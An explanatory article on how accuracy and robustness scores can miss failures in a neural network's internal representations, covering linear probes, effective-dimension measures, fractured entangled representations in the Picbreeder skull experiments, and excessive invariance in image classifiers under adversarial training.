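# When accuracy and robustness scores hide failures in a neural network's internal representation

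## What accuracy and robustness scores measure, and what they leave out

A neural network is a program that passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and training adjusts these computations until the outputs match known answers. Developers then usually judge the network by its accuracy and robustness. Accuracy on held-out data is the share of right answers on examples that resemble the training data but were not used in training. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the data change. Both scores are based on the network's outputs, so a network can do well on both while its internal encoding no longer separates inputs that differ in ways that matter to its users.

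### Representations, readouts and probes

The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one axis for each unit of the layer. The last step of an image classifier, the *readout*, usually just computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Because the readout is so simple, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured representations at the penultimate layer, directly before the readout. If two inputs have the same representation there, the network must give them the same answer. A representation's *resolution* along a dimension, such as count, position or severity, is how well it separates inputs that differ along that dimension.

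To find out what a representation contains, researchers run labelled inputs through the network and train a much smaller linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, to predict some property of the input from the activations. The activations are called *frozen features* because the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned parameters, and g converts the result into a prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced this tool and reported that it can reveal problems that are not apparent from a model's loss and error alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), high probe accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret,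 because the property may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode.

### Accuracy is an average, and so is robustness

Let D be a distribution of inputs paired with their correct answers. A model's accuracy on D is the probability that it answers correctly on an example drawn from D. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) similarly defines error as an expectation over a distribution. When D is the distribution of the training data, this probability is called *in-distribution (ID) accuracy* and is estimated on a held-out test set.

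*Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness* is calculated the same way, but with a different data distribution D. *Tropical Attention* (2025) defines a model as generalising out of distribution if its average loss on the new distribution stays comparable to its average loss on the training distribution.

How researchers measure robustness depends on what changes between the training and test distributions. A *corruption shift* alters the inputs, for example with noise or blur, but keeps the same classes, so researchers can run the trained network on the altered inputs and measure its accuracy. A *class-level shift* introduces classes that the network never trained on. The network's readout has no outputs for these classes, so researchers freeze the features, train a new linear probe on the new classes and report the probe's accuracy. A corruption score therefore measures the representation and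 the original readout together, while a class-level score measures how well a new linear readout can classify the new classes from the representation.

A model can perform well under one of these shifts and poorly under the other. Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. In-distribution accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted versions of the same images, although it did not always work. It predicted probe accuracy on the different classes of CIFAR-100 only weakly and inconsistently. The geometry of the networks' representations was a better predictor of that probe accuracy.

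An average can hide a failure because it weights each group of inputs by how common the group is. Two models might behave identically on 99% of inputs, while on the remaining 1% one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. Their accuracies would differ by 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. On a test set of 1,000 examples, a score near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gap would be hard to tell from chance. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a model with high overall accuracy consistently fails to detect a rare, aggressive cancer. The usual remedy is to divide the test set into groups and look at the model's accuracy on the worst one.

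Accuracy scores on shifted data can also hide failures. Across many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and researchers often read this pattern as evidence that models seldom rely on misleading cues. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that the pattern can come from pooling unlike examples, and they identify coherent subsets of the shifted data where it does not hold. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from a second, and looked for the examples that the best models from the first setting got wrong. The researchers also separated out examples that are simply hard to classify.

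However, slicing can only find errors that the model makes on the test, so it can't show that the model has lost something if it still answers every test question correctly.

### A distinction that the test never needs

Suppose each input has a grade s, such as the severity of a disease in a scan. The grade is a whole number from 0 to 9, and all ten grades are equally common. The training label is whether s is at least 5. Encoder A outputs 1 if s is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. Encoder B outputs s itself.

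With a suitable readout, both encoders give 100% accuracy at each of the ten grades, so the score stays at 100% however the frequencies of the grades shift. Nagarajan and colleagues use a worst-case measure, a classifier's largest error over a family of distributions. That error is zero for any family that changes only how often each grade occurs.

If the question becomes "is s at least 7?", a readout of encoder B with its cut-off between 6 and 7 is right every time. With encoder A, grades 0 to 4 all produce a 0, and "no" is the right answer for all of them. Grades 5 to 9 all produce a 1, so any readout must give them the same answer. "Yes" is right for 7, 8 and 9 but wrong for 5 and 6. Two errors in ten gives an accuracy of 80%, and no readout, however complex, can do better. A rule that always answers "no" would score 70%.

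Nagarajan and colleagues built a task of nearly this form from images of handwritten digits, with the first five digits as one class and the other five as the second. During training they varied how often each class appeared with one of two values of a background signal, and at test time they reversed the pairing. A linear classifier's test accuracy fell as the pairing in training grew stronger. This kind of shift is good at exposing reliance on the background, but it doesn't test whether a classifier can tell a 6 from a 7, since both digits have the same label before and after the shift.

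Whether encoder A has failed depends on the task. If the task only requires knowing whether s is at least 5, encoder A compresses the input well, passing on 1 bit instead of the roughly 3.3 needed for the full grade. Real networks also compress in this way, and often benefit. Chou and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with more compact final-layer representations tended to have higher test accuracy. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that dimensionality tends to fall from one processing stage to the next, in both image networks and the visual cortex, and that this makes classes easier to separate with a linear rule.

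*Invariance* is the property that a change in the input leaves the representation or the output unchanged. It is desirable when the change is in lighting or background, but it is a fault when the change alters the correct answer to the model's intended task. An aspect of the input that can vary in this way is a *task-relevant dimension*, and the training label may not cover all such dimensions. Suppose a hospital trains a model to separate mild from serious cases, then uses its features to rank the serious ones by urgency. The difference between grade 5 and grade 9 is now relevant, but encoder A's features do not distinguish these grades.

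### Counting the directions that a representation uses

Probes need labels for the property in question. A cruder check, which needs none, estimates how many directions a set of representations occupies, its *effective dimension*. The calculation starts from the representations of many inputs at one layer, usually with their mean subtracted. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, each of which is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The *participation ratio* is

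PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. All three directions have some variance, but one dominates, so the result is 2 rather than 3. Chun and colleagues describe the measure as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the matrix's rank by one. Chun and colleagues also show that small samples bias the usual estimate downwards. By their approximation, a true value of 100 is estimated as about 33 from a sample of 100 inputs and 100 units.

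*Effective rank* serves the same purpose with a different formula. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value of a matrix by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. For a centred data matrix, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so the example above has singular values in the ratio 2:1:1. Their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an effective rank of about 2.83. Some researchers apply the entropy formula to the covariance eigenvalues instead, which gives about 2.38 for the same data.

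A figure for effective dimension means little unless its formula is named. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that effective rank is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small eigenvalues. *Style or Content?* (2026) applies both measures to the eigenvalues of one 256-unit layer. Across training conditions, effective rank ranges from 1.240 to 1.489 and the participation ratio from 1.055 to 1.133. The terms are also used inconsistently, as *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" as another name for the participation ratio.

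A high effective dimension does not guarantee a good representation. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) computed the effective rank for image networks trained without labels. Within a given training method, higher rank generally went with better probe accuracy, but they found that high rank was necessary, not sufficient, for good performance, and they advise against using it to compare different methods. Effective dimension also doesn't detect every loss of information. Encoders A and B each output one number, so both have a participation ratio of exactly 1, although B distinguishes ten grades and A only two.

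### Lost, unread or organised differently

When a diagnostic suggests that a distinction is missing, there are three possible explanations, and they are easy to confuse.

The encoder may lose information. Encoder A maps grades 5 and 9 to the same number, so no later part of the network can recover the difference from that number. In an extreme case, called *representational collapse*, inputs that should stay apart get the same or nearly the same representation. Fixing the loss requires changing the encoder or supplying the missing information from another source.

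A network's internal representation may contain information that its output doesn't use. A network with encoder B and a readout trained on "is s at least 5?" gives the same answer for grades 5 and 9, as does a network with encoder A. With encoder B, a new readout is enough to fix this. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) describes training a linear probe at every layer of a model that answers questions about images of documents, then comparing the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. If the probe is clearly more accurate, this suggests that the output fails to use some of the information in the model. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can also contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

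The information may also be organised differently, so that one tool misses what another would find. Encoder C has ten units, one for each grade, and switches on only the unit that matches s. It carries the same information as encoder B. But when a linear readout is used to tell whether s is even, it can only place a single cut-off along the number line with B, and the best cut-off gets 60% right. With C, it can give each grade its own weight and get 100% right.

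| Encoder | Best linear readout, "at least 5?" | "At least 7?" | "Even?" | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one number, the label only | 100% | 80% | 60% | 1 |
| B: one number, s | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| C: ten units, one per grade | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 |

On the last question, the linear probe gives the same result whether the encoder has lost the answer or kept it.

Trained networks show the same effect. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two properties of a string of binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network reported both with perfect accuracy on held-out data, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in its penultimate layer.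 When the researchers plotted the representations along the two directions of greatest variance, they saw two clusters that reflected only the easy property. The plot left out the directions that encoded the hard property because they had less variance.

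## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

Like encoders B and C, trained networks can carry the same information in different layouts. Two networks may give the same output for every input, and so get the same score on any test of accuracy or robustness, while their hidden activations look nothing alike. The networks compared below have lost little or no resolution on anything their task needs, but they organise information differently. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

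### Why outputs do not determine a representation

The clearest proof concerns a network simple enough to analyse completely. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. An input x produces the hidden vector h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h, which equals W₂W₁x. Let G be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear transformation that another matrix can undo. Then

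W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)

Replacing a network's input weights W₁ with GW₁ and its readout weights W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ changes its hidden vector from h to Gh. The G⁻¹ in the readout cancels G, so the output stays the same for every input. The original and modified networks therefore get the same score on any test set, whether or not the data have shifted.

Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is always x₁. All four networks in this table are correct on every input. The participation ratios assume that x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance.

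| Hidden units | Readout weights | Hidden distance, (1, 0) to (1, 3) | Hidden distance, (1, 0) to (2, 0) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and 0.1x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.02 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₂ | 1 and −1 | 4.24 | 1 | 1.29 |
| x₁ and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the second hidden unit carries x₂, to which the readout gives no weight. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same correct answer but lie far apart in the hidden layer, while (1, 0) and (2, 0) have different correct answers but lie close together. In the second row, the second unit is multiplied by 0.1, which reverses that pattern. In the third row, x₂ affects both units, and the readout subtracts it out. A suitable G turns any of these three networks into any other. The network in the bottom row has discarded x₂, and no invertible G can turn the others into it,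 because invertible matrices preserve rank. Braun and colleagues therefore derived a fuller formula that covers every optimal solution, including those that discard irrelevant inputs. To show how much freedom the formula leaves, they chose a solution whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

### Which pressures fix the representation

Braun and colleagues then asked whether further requirements would narrow the choice of hidden representation. Adding random noise of variance σ² to the inputs increases the expected loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This term depends only on the product W₂W₁, so all four networks in the table are equally robust to input noise. Error on a second dataset also depends only on this product. A network can therefore generalise well and tolerate noisy inputs with almost any hidden representation.

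Robustness to parameter noise, meaning random changes to the weights, does constrain the internal representation. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs, the first term is the size of the hidden activations and the second is the size of the readout weights. In the table's top network, the input (1, 3) gives hidden activations of 1 and 3, so noise of variance σ² in each readout weight adds (1² + 3²)σ² = 10σ² to the expected squared error. In the bottom network, the same noise adds only σ². The solutions that minimise the expected loss are the same up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden space, so the training data alone determine how similar any two inputs are in that space.

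Braun and colleagues showed that a nonlinear network's internals can also change while its predictions stay the same, although no comparable formula exists for nonlinear networks in general. They trained a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They then rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In another test, they added "nuisance" neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, much like the unit for x₂ in the top row. The outputs stayed exactly the same, but adding noise to the parameters raised test error faster than in the original network.

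The researchers built these alternatives deliberately. They show which representations are possible, and leave open which ones ordinary training produces.

### Two orders of training

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether a network's training history stays visible in its representation. Each pair of small convolutional networks started from identical weights. One network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and the other trained in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same balanced mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence of batches.

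Mutlu compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of representations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, apart from overall scale. The "history score" is 1 minus the average CKA at two layers, so zero means full agreement. After 50,000 shared updates, networks with the two histories averaged 98.480% and 98.316% test accuracy across five pairs. The history score was 0.190, with a 95% interval of 0.161 to 0.219. It had been 0.153 after 10,000 updates, so the difference showed no sign of shrinking, although five pairs are too few to show that it was growing.

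These networks do not compute exactly the same function, since their predictions differed on 2.93% of test images. Mutlu did not measure robustness to shifted data. Linear probes suggest that both networks kept the information they needed. After 10,000 updates in a larger run with 20 pairs, new probes trained on 500 labelled examples per class differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on average. With 50 examples per class the gap was 0.58 points, so the internal difference had a small measured effect, mainly when labels were scarce.

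Mutlu reports no history score for pairs of networks that trained on the digits in the same order but with differently shuffled batches. Some of the 0.190 might appear between any two training runs, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of task order.

### The evolved skull and its trained copy

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that conventional training tends to organise representations badly even when the outputs are right. Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site generated variations on those. The site set no target image.

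A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the image. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the networks' weights between generations and sometimes added neurons and connections.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps on a 256 × 256 image, the trained network's skull was effectively identical to the original. The high score here is the match to the target over every pixel in the training image. The experiment had no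 held-out set, and the researchers did not measure robustness to shifted data.

Because the only input is a pixel position, the researchers could also draw every hidden neuron as an image. They coloured each pixel by the neuron's activation there, with red for low values and blue for high ones. The image shows the neuron's response to every input in the domain, which would be impossible for a language model.

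In the evolved network, only 24 of these pictures show a pattern not already present in an earlier layer. Left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD copy has far more distinct patterns, many with fine, irregular detail that resembles no part of a skull. Its image does not become symmetric until the output layer, after 12 layers of processing.

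Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is *fractured* if the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected, redundant pieces, as when separate computations draw the left and right halves of the same face. It is *entangled* if functions that ought to be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent features have separate ones. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective, typically with SGD, tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

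Neither term implies missing information, since the copy still gives the right colour at every pixel.

### Weight sweeps

The researchers used *weight sweeps* to see what effect the difference in organisation has. They moved one weight through a range of values, kept the others fixed, and redrew the image at each step. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, another makes the skull wink, and most sweeps preserve the symmetry. In the SGD copy, the sweeps distort the image and almost always break the symmetry. In an evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit, whereas in its SGD copy the sweep that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

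*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this gap in general terms, as representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention. A weight sweep is one intervention of this kind, and it is closely related to parameter noise, the only pressure that fixed the representation in the linear case.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, but it alters how much a weight sweep of a given size changes the image. The amount of distortion in a sweep therefore depends partly on the scale of the network's weights. Whether the image changes symmetrically is a better guide to the network's internal organisation than how much it changes.

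### Objections to the comparison

Drawing each neuron treats the neurons as the hidden layer's natural axes, which is questionable because, as the matrix G shows, the same information could look orderly along other axes. Kumar and colleagues redrew the copy's layers along their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and found slightly more order but nothing close to the evolved network. They also swept randomly chosen columns of the weight matrices in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. Only the evolved network still changed in meaningful ways. These tests are good evidence that a rotation would not reveal hidden order in the copy, but they don't rule out an orderly description that needs a more complicated transformation.

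The published figures show selected sweeps, which the researchers judged by eye. They say they chose examples that show both networks at their best while remaining broadly representative, and they released all the sweeps. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. They altered each nonzero weight in turn and asked the model whether the image still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. SGD-trained networks pruned with three standard methods scored zero for the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Only their own pruning method, which removes neurons that nearly duplicate others in the same layer, scored above zero. A weight with almost no effect would also pass, so the score is a better measure of tolerance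 to change than of meaningful control.

The evolved networks also have unusual activation functions, such as sines and Gaussians, and a single Gaussian neuron can produce a symmetric pattern. The main SGD copy could use the same functions and was still disorganised, as were copies that used only ReLUs, so the unusual functions probably did not cause the disorder. However, evolution might not have found an equally tidy representation of the skull without them.

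The wiring may matter more. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's sparse connections, randomised its other weights and retrained it, they got partly organised features with a clear tendency towards vertical symmetry. For each image, the features were most organised at a particular depth. Kumar and colleagues don't blame SGD alone. They cite earlier work in which NEAT, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the original. That would suggest that the fixed target is a cause, with or without gradient descent.

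These results all come from a toy domain in which each network draws one picture, and people had selected the pictures for their appeal. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the networks as a point of comparison, without arguing that Picbreeder is a better way to train.

### Whether the organisation has a cost

In the 2025 comparison, the skull copy made no errors that the evolved network avoided, which left largely open what practical harm the copy's internal representation might cause. Two of the comparison's authors, Lehman and Stanley, later tested one possible harm, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data damages what a network had already learned. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they trained networks on only part of an image, such as the area around the skull's mouth. They gradually changed the target to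 an open mouth and back, for 30 cycles, and measured the error on the rest of the original image.

The evolved networks forgot less than the SGD networks on all four changes that suited the evolved networks' organisation, even though the SGD networks were the best from a search over sizes, activation functions and optimisers. When the change was an X painted across one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot. The advantage therefore depends on whether the new task fits the way the representation is organised.

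This test was biased because the four suitable targets came from sweeping the evolved networks' own weights. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw a skull with an open mouth and another with a smaller nose. The evolved network had again forgotten less after 120 cycles, but it took between 26 and 67 cycles to pull ahead on pixel error. Other edited targets worked less well.

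In their most useful control, the researchers changed the representation of an SGD network directly. During the initial training on the butterfly, they penalised hidden activations that differed between the left and right sides, which reduced later forgetting by 47% on average. Penalising differences between top and bottom, the wrong symmetry, made forgetting worse. This is better evidence that organisation matters than the comparison with evolved networks, because it doesn't depend on Picbreeder's unusual architectures. However, the researchers had to know the right symmetry beforehand.

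Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, tried to avoid that requirement in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026). They trained a second network to reconstruct the first network's activations, and rewarded the first network for activations that were easy to reconstruct. The first network drew the butterfly with visibly more regular internals. The same method helped a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn division modulo 97. The transformer reached 99% accuracy on held-out problems in about one twelfth of the training steps it needed with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The speed-up shows that the method is useful, but it is only indirect evidence that a fractured representation had been slowing the transformer down.

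### The extension to large models

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models may have the same problem, which could limit their ability to generalise, create and keep learning. In their best-known example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different kinds of objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They also report that in April 2025 GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words.

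Errors like these are weak evidence about a model's internals. GPT-3 might have had two mechanisms for addition, or a single mechanism that received a poorer encoding of the animals. Correct answers don't count against the hypothesis either, because the skull copy is correct everywhere and still fractured. Looking inside the model is more informative, and Kumar and colleagues cite studies that found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules instead of one general procedure. But these studies had no well-organised network with the same outputs to use as a standard, as the skull experiment did.

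Conventional training does not always entangle what should be separate. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports experiments with small transformers trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences. The researchers could predict how many dimensions the networks would use and how these would divide into separate subspaces. The networks tended to factor their activations early in training, even when this made their predictions less accurate. Recurrent networks also learned factored representations. The factors in these networks are subspaces that can span many neurons, so drawings of individual neurons, like those of the skull, could miss them.

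## Image classifiers that ignore changes which alter the right answer

The trained copy of the skull network coloured every pixel correctly, so its disorderly internals did not reduce its accuracy on the task. An image classifier can have a more serious fault, giving the same answer, and sometimes identical scores for every class, to two images that any person would label differently. Held-out accuracy rarely exposes this fault because test sets seldom contain such pairs. Some training methods that raise a robustness score also make the fault worse.

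### Two opposite errors

Most work on classifier robustness concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs deliberately altered to produce a wrong answer. In the familiar kind, the network is too sensitive to an irrelevant change, so an alteration too faint for people to notice makes it label a picture of a cat "truck". The opposite error is *excessive invariance*, where the network still outputs "cat" after somebody has altered the picture so that people see a truck.

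*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defined this second error. It compares the network with an *oracle*, an ideal labeller that in practice is usually a person. An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an input altered in a way that changes the oracle's label but leaves the network's output, or its activations at a chosen layer, unchanged. An image of a cat that the network labels "truck" can count as either error, depending on how it was made. It shows too much sensitivity if it came from slightly changing a correctly classified image of a cat, and too much invariance if it came from changing an image of a truck into one of a cat.

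They also give an example that can be checked by hand. Points lie on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. A classifier computes each point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate. It still reached perfect accuracy on the test data, because a typical coordinate on the outer sphere is only about 1 and dropping one barely changes the distance. Raising the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere to about 10 moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier's answer stays the same. A random sample from the outer sphere practically never includes such a point, so the test score stays perfect.

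### Swapping the content under fixed class scores

Jacobsen and colleagues looked for this fault in trained image classifiers by building a network in which every step is invertible. Its final vector has as many numbers as the image, and running the network backwards recovers the image exactly. They trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A fixed set of 1,000 numbers in the final vector serves as the class scores, or *logits*, and the classifier does not use the rest. Its top choice was wrong on 29.5% of validation images, close to the 30.4% error rate of ResNet-18, a common network of the time.

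The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but its 1,000 class scores exactly matched the first image's. They could pair almost any visible content with almost any set of scores. An ordinary network, ResNet-152, gave similar results when they adjusted one image's pixels until its class scores approximately matched another's.

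Some of this insensitivity is unavoidable. The classifier reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image to 1,000 scores, so a vast range of images must share any given set of scores. The experiment showed that this range includes fairly natural-looking pictures of other objects.

The invertible network's answer does not use its leftover numbers, but the missing distinction could be recovered from them. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the leftover numbers of their MNIST network. It got 0.34% of test digits wrong, slightly fewer than the 0.39% that the network's own class scores got wrong. The leftover numbers and the class scores therefore both contained evidence for the right digit.

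### Why the usual training loss permits it

Classifiers normally train on the *cross-entropy* loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, whether the network reached that figure from one feature of the image or from twenty. Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an image x with label y, class scores s and leftover numbers n,

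I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The last term is the information that the leftovers, n, add about the label once the scores, s, are known. Minimising cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(y; s) but does not push the network to move further evidence about the class out of n, so once a few features predict the label well, the rest can stay unused.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by adding a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that indicated the digit. A ResNet made no errors when the pixel was present but misclassified 73.8% of test images without it, although the digits were unchanged. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training. When the researchers paired textures with digits at random, the error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. In these experiments, in-distribution accuracy stayed high but robustness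 to the shift was very poor.

One proposed remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the leftover numbers, while the main network trains to make that classifier fail. On ordinary MNIST, this left test error almost unchanged, at 0.38%, and made the leftover numbers much less informative about the label. On images with the planted pixel removed, the method reduced the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%. The theorem behind the method assumes that the leftover numbers carry no information about the label. Training did not achieve this, since a classifier that used only those numbers still identified 72% of ordinary test digits.

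### Robustness training that increases invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines how training a network to resist small image changes affects excessive invariance. The standard method is *adversarial training*. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the loss, and the network then trains on the changed image with its original label. The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change up to a size ε. Using this score assumes that no change up to that size alters the right answer.

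Their definition takes in cases where the assumption fails. Let f be the classifier, O the oracle, and x an image that f classifies correctly. An altered image x* is an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example if

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ⊥ stands for "no recognisable class", so an alteration that turns a digit into meaningless scribble does not count. The size limit rules out a trivial attack in which an ordinary 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 is treated as an altered version of any correctly classified 8.

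Tramèr and colleagues generated such images for MNIST by searching the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and copying parts of it onto the original. Changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. They did not design the images to fool any particular network. One limit restricted the number of pixels changed, and successful images under it differed from the original in about 26 of 784 pixels. Another limit allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

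Forty people then labelled these images mixed with unmodified digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Attacks succeeded on 55 of the 100 images with few changed pixels, 21 of 100 at the 0.3 limit and 37 of 100 at 0.4. At 0.4, 88% of the hand-made images succeeded. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

The table shows how often several networks agreed with the new human labels on images that had changed class. "Adversarially trained" refers to a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and Binary-ABS is a different kind of defence.

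| Network | Unmodified digits | Few pixels changed | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Every pixel by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Accuracy on unmodified digits is the same in every row, and the two defended networks do worse than the undefended one in every other column. Binary-ABS had a published robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.4, measured against the original labels. The adversarially trained network's designers did not claim robustness to changes of 0.4 or to changes to a few pixels, so only its 0% score contradicts a claim they made. The figures for 0.3 probably rest on few images, because that attack seldom succeeded.

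A 2019 defence by Zhang and others comes with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter the network's correct answer. On Tramèr and colleagues' 100 automatically generated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original answer even when a change within that limit turns the digit into a different one.

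The researchers also trained a series of networks against changes of increasing size. As the size limit rose, robust accuracy increased, but the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Resistance to faint alterations mostly stops at the limit used in training, but the networks' invariance extended to larger changes. For example, a network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

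### The tradeoff and its assumptions

The tradeoff follows from using a simple distance to decide which changes are small. A distance is *aligned* with the oracle if, for every image, every other image of its class is nearer than any image of a different class. Pixel distances are not aligned. Shifting a digit sideways alters many pixels but doesn't change its class, while redrawing one stroke can change the class by altering only a few pixels.

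Suppose alignment fails at an image x, so that at least one image of x's own class is no closer to x than the nearest image of another class, which lies at distance ε*. If the network is robust at x only for changes smaller than ε*, it may still misclassify that same-class image. If it is robust beyond ε*, it must wrongly give x's label to the nearest image of the other class, so no single limit prevents both errors. Finding an aligned distance to use instead is not easy, because such a distance would already solve the classification task by letting one label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

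The argument assumes that robustness covers changes in every direction equally, up to one fixed size, so it does not apply to training that protects only against changes known to be irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often. Those trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

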